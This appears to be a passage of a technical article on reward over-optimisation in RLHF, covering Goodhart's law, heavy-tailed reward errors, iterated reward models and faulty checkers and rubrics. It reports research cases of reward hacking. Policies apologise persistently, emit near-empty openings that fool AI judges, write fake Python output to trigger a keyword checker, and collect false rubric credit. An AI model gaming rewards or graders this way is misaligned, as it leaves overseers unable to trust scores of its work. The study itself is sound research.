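| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28–64% | 22–40% |
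| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 19–47% | 3–13% |

If 64% of translations get the top mark, then in at least 17% of groups of four (0.64⁴) all four translations will get it, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups. The share is higher if every translation of an easy sentence gets the top mark.

Many of the top marks were undeserved. In one test involving idioms, slang and specialist terms, the judges had to rank an expert's translation above one by a much weaker model. Gemini succeeded in 51% of cases and DeepSeek in 47% when they scored each translation alone, compared with 89% and 82% when they scored the two together. Ties counted as failures, so the lower figures partly reflect identical marks rather than a preference for the worse translation.

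Yang and colleagues also trained a translation policy with a reward model that scored each translation alone. The reward soon came close to its maximum and stayed there. Meanwhile, a separate judge's average score for translations from English into seven other European languages fell from 65.7 to 8.2, as the policy tended to answer in English. Training with a reward model that scored translations together raised the judge's score to 83.9. Both reward models had learned only from Chinese–English examples, so their training languages don't explain the difference. The failure doesn't require a maximum reward, since a Bradley–Terry reward model, which has none, also led the policy to answer in the wrong language, though quality fell much less.

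Rubric scores rise in steps because many criteria apply a cutoff to something gradual. Suppose a report earns credit for citing at least three sources. The first two sources earn nothing, the third earns the criterion's full weight, and any further sources earn nothing. Each such criterion adds a step to the total score equal to its weight, and the score is flat between steps.

With ten equally weighted pass/fail criteria, there are 252 ways to meet exactly five, all earning the same reward. Unequal weights can separate these combinations, giving up to 1,024 different totals instead of eleven. Even then, a response that meets a criterion very well earns no more than one that barely meets it. If the judge is inconsistent, a borderline response sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Its average reward then changes gradually with quality instead of jumping, but individual scores are noisier.

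### Responses unlike the training data

Comparisons determine scores only for the kinds of response they cover. Liu and colleagues explain this with a reward model that adds up weighted features, r = η·φ(x, y), where φ is a list of the response's features and η the list of their weights. The likelihood of the labels depends only on

η · [φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)].

If the two responses in a pair never differ in some feature, that feature's weight has no effect on the likelihood. For example, if no response in the data contains an emoji, a reward model that adds 10 points for every emoji fits the comparisons exactly as well as one that ignores them, and the bonus does no harm until the policy produces an emoji.

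A pattern that held in the comparisons may also stop holding once the policy exploits it. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy learned to apologise persistently to get those scores, and training collapsed.

Unlimited data from the starting policy wouldn't necessarily fix this. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) assume that no setting of the reward model's parameters matches human preferences exactly. Under that assumption, training finds the parameters that best approximate those preferences on the responses in the data, and they generally aren't the best parameters for a later policy's responses.

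For example, suppose quality rises with length up to 500 words and then falls, the starting policy writes between 100 and 300 words, and the reward model can represent only a straight line. More comparisons between the starting policy's responses would make the estimate of the upward slope more precise, but the reward model would still score a 1,000-word response above a 500-word one.

### Fresh comparisons

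The direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied this with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and proxies of 70 or 160 million, all very small by current standards. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every set-up with eight random seeds.

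The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence if each round restarted from the original policy. For most methods, gains were small after three rounds.

Proxies trained on all the comparisons collected so far did best, but by the fourth round they had four times as much data as in the first, which would help even if none of it were fresh. Proxies trained only on the latest comparisons also did much better than the first-round proxies, with no more data, so fresh comparisons help in themselves.

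Restarting the policy each round also mattered, because it prevented over-optimisation from carrying over, though it discarded whatever the previous policy had learned. When each round instead continued from the previous round's policy, over-optimisation in the second round did lasting damage, and the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final policies worked better, but the runs that had over-optimised most still didn't recover.

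Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds in every set-up. Wolf and colleagues compared the spread of proxy and gold scores as well as their averages, and found that the two sets of scores diverged again at high KL divergence in every round. Each new proxy is accurate for the policy used to generate its comparisons, but optimisation then moves the next policy away from those responses. Repeated retraining would settle on a stable reward model if small changes in the reward always led to small changes in the policy, but policy training doesn't guarantee this.

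Gao and colleagues' prediction for fresh labels also implies shrinking gains, but these results don't test their formula, which assumes that each stage continues from the last.

Shorter rounds alone don't remove the problem. The method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, using simulated choices. Earlier algorithms of this type improved for a number of batches and then deteriorated sharply. Lower learning rates delayed the decline but reduced performance. A small change to the policy update rule prevented the decline.

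### Updating the reward model without new labels

New labels are expensive, so some researchers reuse the old ones. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model at intervals on the original comparisons, but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likelier to write. For a policy π and starting policy π₀, the weight of a pair is

π(chosen) · π(rejected) / [π₀(chosen) · π₀(rejected)].

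On average, this reproduces the loss that fresh responses from the current policy would give. The method beat standard RLHF and DPO on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But the weights can become extreme. If the current policy makes each token of two 100-token responses 5% more likely, the pair's weight is about 17,000, and a few such pairs can dominate training. Reweighting also can't supply missing examples, so if no response in the data contains an emoji, the reweighted data still won't show what annotators think of emojis.

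Huang and colleagues instead update the reward model at every training step. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal vectors the policy computes as it processes a response. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a new comparison, with the higher-scoring one as the winner. To save computing time, it updates only the scoring layer and the component that reads the hidden states.

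In one experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge, was 30.2% with a fixed reward model and 38.2% with R2M. Updating the scoring layer alone gave 31.8%, and replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 26.4%, so most of the gain depended on the hidden states. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

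Late in training, the policy's responses to a prompt became more alike, and the reward model gave them almost identical scores. R2M made this worse, so the researchers added a loss term that spreads the scores out. A plateau can therefore form because the policy's responses no longer vary enough, even if the reward model can score good responses above bad ones.

R2M takes its labels from the reward model's own ranking, which limits the errors it can correct. If an empty apology scores highest, R2M treats it as the winner and trains the reward model to prefer it more strongly. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a similar method that discards responses with ambiguous scores before using the rest as positive and negative examples. An overrated apology would still count as a positive example if its score were unambiguous.

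## How optimisation selects a reward model's errors

A reward model's errors can average zero over all the responses a policy might write and still be large for the highest-scoring response. A response may get a high score because it is good, because the reward model overrates it, or both, so picking the highest-scoring response favours overrated responses along with good ones. The same effect in auctions is called the winner's curse. When several bidders estimate the value of the same item, *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) explains, the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated most.

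The effect doesn't require many candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an example in which a change makes a system worse by some amount e, and the developer measures it with a test that is right on average but has normally distributed noise with standard deviation e. If the developer keeps such changes only when the test shows an improvement, the measurements of those kept are too high by about 1.53e on average. The changes therefore look like improvements of about 0.53e on average, although each makes the system worse by e.

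### Normal errors

The proxy reward U is the sum of a response's quality V and the reward model's error X. If V and X are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, then U has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest proxy reward among 100 responses averages 1.41 × 2.51 ≈ 3.55. Quality and error have the same distribution, so on average each makes up half of any given score. Choosing the response with the highest proxy reward therefore raises quality by about 1.77 on average, and the rest of the gain is error.

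When the variances differ, the expected quality of a response with score u is

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

With an error variance of 3, quality accounts for a quarter of the score's variance. Choosing the best of 100 samples then raises proxy reward by 5.02 on average and quality by 1.25. Gao and colleagues show that the formula also holds approximately for errors with other distributions, if the errors are small and bounded.

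With both variances at 1, larger samples give these average gains:

| Samples (n) | Proxy reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The gap between the columns widens, but quality never falls. A developer who keeps searching is increasingly disappointed and still better off.

Training with a KL penalty gives the same result. The best policy, π ∝ π₀ · exp(U/β), raises the averages of quality V and error X by 1/β each, at a KL divergence of 1/β². Average quality and the average proxy reward U therefore rise linearly with d = √KL, by d and 2d respectively. Errors of this kind can explain why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy, but not why the fitted gold-reward curves eventually fall.

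Correcting the overestimate is easy if the error variance is known. In the example, the developer halves every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking changes only if some scores are noisier than others. A response that scores 3 with an error variance of 3 has an expected quality of 0.75, while one that scores 2 with an error variance of 1 has an expected quality of 1.

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

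In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In the regressional form, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for the proxy also selects for noise. Selecting on a proxy with normal, independent error is an example. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this form with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player.

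In the extremal form, optimisation reaches cases where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between the two forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and argues that the extremal form is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

The other two forms are causal, where the policy adds a feature that accompanies good answers without making them good, and adversarial, where the policy manipulates the proxy.

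Gao and colleagues traced the decline mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data, which is extremal Goodhart. They think regressional Goodhart explains the gap between the proxy and gold rewards early in optimisation. Their formula for normal errors rules out a decline, so at least one of its assumptions must fail in practice. The errors may have heavier tails than quality does, depend on quality, or include narrow peaks that were not visible in the training data.

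### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x increases. Formally, e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. A power law has a heavy tail, unlike a normal distribution, which has a light tail.

Suppose quality is still normal with variance 1, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. An error above 10 has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a quality above 5 about 1 in 3.5 million. Nearly all the responses that score above 10 therefore score that high because of a large error, and their quality is close to average. If both distributions were normal with equal variance, the most likely way to score 10 would be a quality of 5 and an error of 5.

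When a proxy's error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, best-of-n sampling first raises quality and then lowers it, because in a large enough sample the selected response almost always has the most extreme error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls this the strong form of Goodhart's law. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy values. Independent heavy-tailed noise still counts as regressional in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, so a decline doesn't by itself prove that the policy has reached unfamiliar responses. With independent errors alone, the decline stops at the starting policy's average quality, so the result is no worse than without optimisation.

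### A KL penalty may not help

Developers use the KL penalty to limit the damage from errors like these. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely when the proxy reward has a heavy tail.

Their theorem assumes that the proxy reward of the starting policy's responses has a heavy upper tail and a finite mean, and that the reward depends only on the finished response. Under these assumptions, for any M, however high, and any ε above zero, however small, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the starting policy below ε. The theorem doesn't require the error to be independent of quality.

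The proof constructs such a policy. It first shifts the scores so that their average under the starting policy is zero, then chooses a high threshold t. The starting policy has probability p of scoring above t. The new policy multiplies the probability of each response scoring above t by c/(pt), where c is any positive constant, so their total probability rises to c/t. It scales down the probabilities of the remaining responses to compensate.

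The boosted responses each score more than t and together have probability c/t, so for large t they raise the average score by at least about c. The KL divergence is close to

(c/t) · log((c/t) / p),

which is less than (c/t) · log(1/p) once t exceeds c. Because the tail is heavy, p eventually exceeds e^(−at) for any positive a, so log(1/p) is less than a·t and the divergence is less than about a·c. Since a can be as small as one likes, the divergence goes to zero as t grows, while the gain in reward stays at c or more.

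With the 1/x³ tail and c = 10, a threshold of 1,000 raises the average score by 15 at a divergence of 0.15. A threshold of 100,000 gives the same gain at a divergence of 0.0024. With an exponential tail, p = e^(−t), the divergence of the same construction approaches 10 as the threshold rises.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality has a light tail, a policy with a tiny KL divergence must have almost the same average quality as the starting policy. Almost all of the gain in proxy reward is then error, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. No choice of β prevents this, because in the formula π ∝ π₀ · exp(U/β), the exponential grows faster than the probabilities shrink, so the weights add up to infinity and no best policy exists.

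If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's average quality instead rises without limit as β shrinks to zero.

The theorem proves that harmful policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. In the example with a threshold of 100,000, the policy raises the probability of a group of responses from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁴. Responses that rare would almost certainly never appear in the samples an algorithm learns from. Best-of-n sampling can't make such a jump either, because it multiplies the probability of any response by at most n. The theorem also applies only approximately to a model with a maximum response length, because such a model can write only finitely many responses, so their scores have a maximum.

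### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal. For 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores were also roughly normal, but it was unclear whether Starling's were heavy-tailed.

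Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored only 2.2, and its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. It is not worth exploiting, because a policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the Llama model and an average reward less than 0.03 higher.

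The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and better methods may find higher scores. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe TOMPA, a newer attack that searches directly over tokens and finds nonsensical text with abnormally high scores. They agree, though, that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

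Zhang and colleagues therefore created heavy tails to test their effect, raising the absolute value of each proxy score to a power κ of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This never changes which of two responses scores higher, so best-of-n would choose the same responses. But it does change the spacing between scores. With κ = 8, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004, a score of 1 stays the same, and a score of 2 becomes 256. Middling responses end up with nearly equal scores, and the highest scores end up far above the rest.

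The experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO, and a stronger reward model provided the gold reward. When the proxy scores were made heavy-tailed, the gold reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. With the original scores, the two rewards did not clearly diverge in this way. The spacing of the scores can therefore cause over-optimisation even if their order stays the same, although few real reward models would have spacing this extreme.

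Replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence largely prevented the collapse, and the gold reward typically rose and levelled off. KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π₀, whereas Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio and then takes the logarithm, so it penalises a huge increase in the probability of a few responses far more heavily. For the policy that raises the probability of a group of responses from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁴, the KL divergence is 0.0024 and the order-2 Rényi divergence is about 16. The best policy under an order-2 limit weights each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds some cutoff, rather than exponentially in the score.

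### Errors that depend on quality

If real reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed error can't easily explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that error and quality aren't independent. They also don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

Their counterexample shows that a small dependence between error and quality can stop selection for higher scores from finding better responses. Quality is normally distributed with variance 1. Ordinary responses, with a quality between −1 and 1, have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have no error. At every level of quality, the errors average zero and have a light tail. The probability that a response scores above 6 because its quality is above 6 is about 1 in a billion, while the probability that it is an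 ordinary response with an error large enough to score above 6 is about 1 in 800. Almost all the top scorers are therefore ordinary responses with a quality of at most 1, however high the developer sets the bar. If the errors had been independent of quality, a higher bar would have kept selecting better responses.

Quality falls below its starting level when the most overrated responses are also bad ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with a single prompt and three possible responses:

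| Response | Starting probability | Quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare exploit | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy ranks the two common responses correctly, so it would look reliable in a test on typical responses. Best-of-n sampling then produces these averages:

| Samples (n) | Chance that the exploit wins | Proxy reward | Quality |
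|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The quality column rises and falls even though every score is between 0 and 1 and the exploit leads by only 0.02. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the size of that lead makes no difference. It does matter under a KL penalty. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy produces the exploit about 5% of the time and has an average quality of 0.86. At β = 0.005, the exploit rate rises to 69% and average quality drops to 0.55.

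An accurate proxy can fail in the same way. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which an analyst fits a model to noise-free outcomes of randomly chosen treatments. The model is accurate on average, but the treatment it predicts to be best has a real outcome of zero. Testing the model on fresh data of the same kind doesn't reveal the problem, because very little of that data falls in the range that contains the optimised choice.

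### Text instead of turtles

An early documented example of a narrow peak comes from image generation. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion to follow prompts more closely. A second model, LLaVA, described each image, and the reward measured how similar the description was to the prompt.

Training an image model on rewards from LLaVA, a vision-language model, worked for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". But when the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the image model learned to write something like the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. LLaVA was susceptible to text inside images, so misspelt text could earn the reward for a correct count.

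Black and colleagues had no general remedy for over-optimisation. They picked out by eye the last version of each model before its output deteriorated, and used that version for the sample images they presented.

### Credit for empty answers

A policy can learn to fool an AI judge even when the judge compares each response with a known correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence surged. It had learned to write only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, consistently marked as correct.

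The researchers then tested ten near-empty responses on five sets of reasoning questions. Some were openings like these, in several languages, and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. None contained an answer, so every pass was an error. The table gives the average share of passes and the highest share for any one response on any one set.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
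| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

All these judges are old by current standards, so the rates are weak evidence about today's models. They are more informative when contrasted with the judges' accuracy on normal responses, where Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance). Its errors were concentrated on responses that a normal policy would hardly ever write, which is a clear case of extremal Goodhart. The reward was pass or fail, so heavy tails did not contribute.

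The weakness extends beyond the exact phrases tested. The researchers searched for text similar to "Thought process:" and found "Mental process", which GPT-4o accepted 16.1% of the time on one set of maths questions. A filter for known phrases would therefore miss some similar ones.

Zhao and colleagues' main remedy was to train a judge on examples of the fault. They generated 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these and 160,000 ordinary graded responses. The new judge passed near-empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst. A judge fine-tuned on the ordinary responses alone passed near-empty responses 1.1% of the time on average and 11.5% at worst, so most of the improvement came from the ordinary grading data, and the truncated solutions mainly helped with the worst case. Agreement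 with human graders was 0.90 for the new judge and 0.91 for the one trained without truncated solutions.

A simpler fix is to hide the question from the judge and show it only the response and the correct answer. For Qwen2.5-72B, this cut the average rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On a set of general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to assess the answer, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

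Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Voting cancels only errors that vary between verdicts, so it doesn't remove an error the judge makes nearly every time.

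## How a policy exploits pass/fail thresholds

A pass/fail reward gives the same score to good answers and to bad ones that pass by mistake, so training can make both more common. How much a policy exploits these mistakes depends on how common they are at the start of training and whether the bad answers share a feature that the policy can learn to reproduce.

### One prompt, three kinds of answer

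Suppose that 20% of the starting policy's answers to a prompt are good and pass, 5% are bad but pass by mistake, and 75% fail. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0. The best policy, π ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β), multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, which is e², or about 7.39, when β = 0.5. The weights before rescaling are

good: 0.20 × 7.39 = 1.48; bad but passing: 0.05 × 7.39 = 0.37; failing: 0.75.

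The three weights add up to 2.60, so the best policy gives 56.9% good answers, 14.2% bad answers that pass and 28.9% failures. Lowering β turns more failures into passes, but good answers remain four times as common as bad ones that pass. As β approaches zero, the share of bad answers that pass rises towards 20%.

Now suppose the reward comes from a reward model with a narrow peak, which scores the bad answers 1.5 instead of 1. The table compares the two cases.

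| β | Good (bad answers score 1) | Bad (score 1) | Good (bad answers score 1.5) | Bad (score 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 9.5% | 35.8% | 14.8% |
| 0.5 | 56.9% | 14.2% | 45.7% | 31.1% |
| 0.2 | 78.4% | 19.6% | 24.6% | 74.8% |
| Limit at 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 100% |

With the narrow peak, the share of good answers rises to about 46% and then falls to zero, much like the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments. With the pass/fail reward, the share never falls. The threshold increases false passes up to fourfold, but it also caps their share because it can't rank a bad answer above a good one.

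For the same reason, a threshold removes any pressure to improve beyond it, and excellent answers become no more common among the good ones.

The cap applies to each prompt separately, so an average over prompts can be misleading. Suppose that for half the prompts, 40% of answers are good and none pass by mistake, while for the other half, no answers are good and 10% pass by mistake. The averages are again 20% and 5%. But as β approaches zero, all answers to the second half of the prompts become false passes, so half of all answers are bad.

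### Quality above the cutoff

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a policy loses when a cutoff hides differences in quality. They trained an image model to draw a box around an object in a photograph, and scored each box from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one. One version of the model trained on this score, and two others on pass/fail rewards with cutoffs at 0.5 and 0.75. The versions differed only in their reward. All three used the same training method, which maximises the log-probability of exceeding a reward level, averaged over all levels. A pass/fail reward has only one level to exceed.

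The table gives the approximate share of test images on which the predicted box exceeded each level of overlap.

| Training reward | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap itself | 78% | 63% | 39% |
| Pass above 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| Pass above 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |

Each pass/fail version matched the continuous one up to its cutoff and did worse above it. Sampling more boxes per image during training didn't close the gap, since extra samples can't restore information that the reward leaves out. No bad box passes by mistake in this test, so the test measures this loss of signal separately from exploitation.

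A continuous reward doesn't guarantee progress beyond a threshold either. In another experiment, Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a small language model to speed up C++ programs. A program that gave wrong results scored 0 and a correct one scored its speed-up, so an unchanged copy of the original scored 1. At first, 74.4% of attempts were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Training with GRPO taught the policy to copy the original program. Over 98% of its programs were then correct, with an average reward just below 1. The researchers' method, which gives more weight to rare high scores, raised the average to 2.92, although fewer programs were correct.

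### How training exceeds the cap

The cap describes the best policy under the formula, and real training may not find that policy. A language model doesn't store a separate probability for each response, so an update that makes one false pass more likely also makes similar responses more likely, including on other prompts. If those responses also pass by mistake, the policy has found new false passes, including some that the starting policy would almost never have written.

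A policy can exploit false passes only if they have something in common. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which are equally likely for all responses of the same correctness, from systematic errors, which depend on a property such as format or a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

Random errors mainly weaken the signal. If a checker passes wrong answers with probability a and fails correct ones with probability b, a correct answer earns 1 − a − b more on average than a wrong one. With a at 50% and b at 5%, a correct answer still earns 0.45 more. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best average unit-test score a policy reached was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, and 0.878 when half of all wrong answers passed. With both rates at 50%, where passing is unrelated to correctness, it was 0.781. Most of these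 figures come from a single run, and a best score can't show whether performance later declined.

Systematic errors can do much more harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums of decimal numbers. Training with an exact checker raised the share of correct answers from about 20% to about 90%. The researchers then planted faults in the checker.

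One faulty checker accepted any answer close enough to the correct one. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer passed, so almost all responses earned the same reward and improvement stalled. This doesn't in itself break the cap, since every remaining bad answer in the three-way example also passes once the failing answers have disappeared.

Another checker accepted any response that contained a chosen word. With "Certainly", the policy added the word to otherwise normal solutions, and accuracy again levelled off below what the exact checker achieved. With "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. The "python" result breaks the cap, because when a checker passes every correct answer, the best policy under the formula never gives fewer correct answers than the starting policy.

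Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how well responses containing the planted phrase did the task before the fault had any effect. They measured this as the average advantage an exact checker would give those responses. In further runs with three-token phrases, common phrases with a negative average tended to cause collapse, while those with a positive average tended to cause a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative average became even rarer and did no harm.

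A checker's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to how much it will harm the final policy. When the researchers halved the range of accepted answers, so that it covered errors on only one side of the correct answer, fewer wrong answers passed at first, but the final policy was worse. Using the exact checker on every tenth step largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step.

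Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that nobody had planted. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on 250 Python tasks, each with about three tests, and used a much larger set of tests to find programs that had passed by mistake. These false passes made up about 15% of passing programs before training, 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last quarter. The share hardly changed, as the formula predicts.

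The false passes shared little that the policy could learn. On the task that produced the most persistent ones, Zhang confirmed 55 programs as wrong, and no two were the same. False passes were concentrated on certain tasks, making up 45.9% of passes on tasks that an audit had flagged before training and 2.1% on the rest. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was false, so the update from those groups favoured only programs that had passed by mistake.

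The damage was small, since training on the larger test set instead raised the pass rate on new tasks by only 0.2 percentage points. Only about half of the apparent false passes were wrong programs, and many of the others came from faults in the extra tests. Zhang found no growth in false passes in two other small models either, but larger models, or models trained for longer, might still learn to exploit such errors.

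### False credit in rubrics

A rubric applies many pass/fail thresholds at once, and a judge can wrongly pass a response on any of them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with one of two AI judges marking the criteria. They checked the marks with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that played no part in training. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

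The researchers tested the policy every 25 steps and looked at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the verifier marked as met but had not marked as met in the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel rejects:

exploitation rate = Σ w · N · J / Σ w · N.

The sums cover every criterion of every test prompt. For each criterion, w is its weight, N is 1 if it is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if all three panel judges reject it and 0 otherwise. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 50, and the panel unanimously rejects some of those with a total weight of 20, the rate is 40%.

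| Verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Requiring a unanimous rejection makes these estimates conservative. But a rising rate doesn't prove that false credit became more common, because the rate also rises when genuine improvements run out. The policy trained with the weak verifier did get worse later in training on HealthBench, where a different judge applied criteria written by physicians. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier ended at 0.316. The exploitation rate also rose by about 25 percentage points in larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

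Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to help sort 53,447 false credits into three types. In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion, for instance by listing several items without the required explanation of each. In 34.6%, the verifier credited something that the response implied but never stated. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of types was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more of the near misses that verifiers already accepted, rather than finding a new exploit like the invented Python output.

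### A warning sign that needs no judge

Checking every criterion with three leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised a cheaper measure, the self-internalisation gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They show the policy the rubric, sample ten responses to each prompt, and then calculate how likely the policy would have been to write the same responses without seeing the rubric:

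gap = average of [log π(y | prompt) − log π(y | prompt and rubric)], per token.

The gap is negative on average because the responses come from the policy that can see the rubric. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same responses without seeing the rubric. This is a useful target because, throughout training, the panel gave high scores to responses written with the rubric (0.75 to 0.83 for medical questions, compared with at most 0.38 without it).

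Across the four main runs, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak verifier's own score didn't peak until at or near the end of training, so it was not useful for deciding when to stop.

A fault in the rubric itself doesn't show up in the gap. In the medical run with the strong verifier, for example, the gap kept closing until the end, and three judge models using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. But when the same models compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the base model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall score fell by 1.02.

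The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria against errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, average answer length grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of content criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria met against errors or unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

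The 78.4% figure is partly due to the instructions for the comparison without a rubric, under which the judges had to score conciseness and pay special attention to false claims. The loss was also smaller on HealthBench prompts, at 0.24 points overall, and no human experts compared the answers. Even so, training a policy against a strong verifier that applies a rubric almost correctly can make its answers worse.

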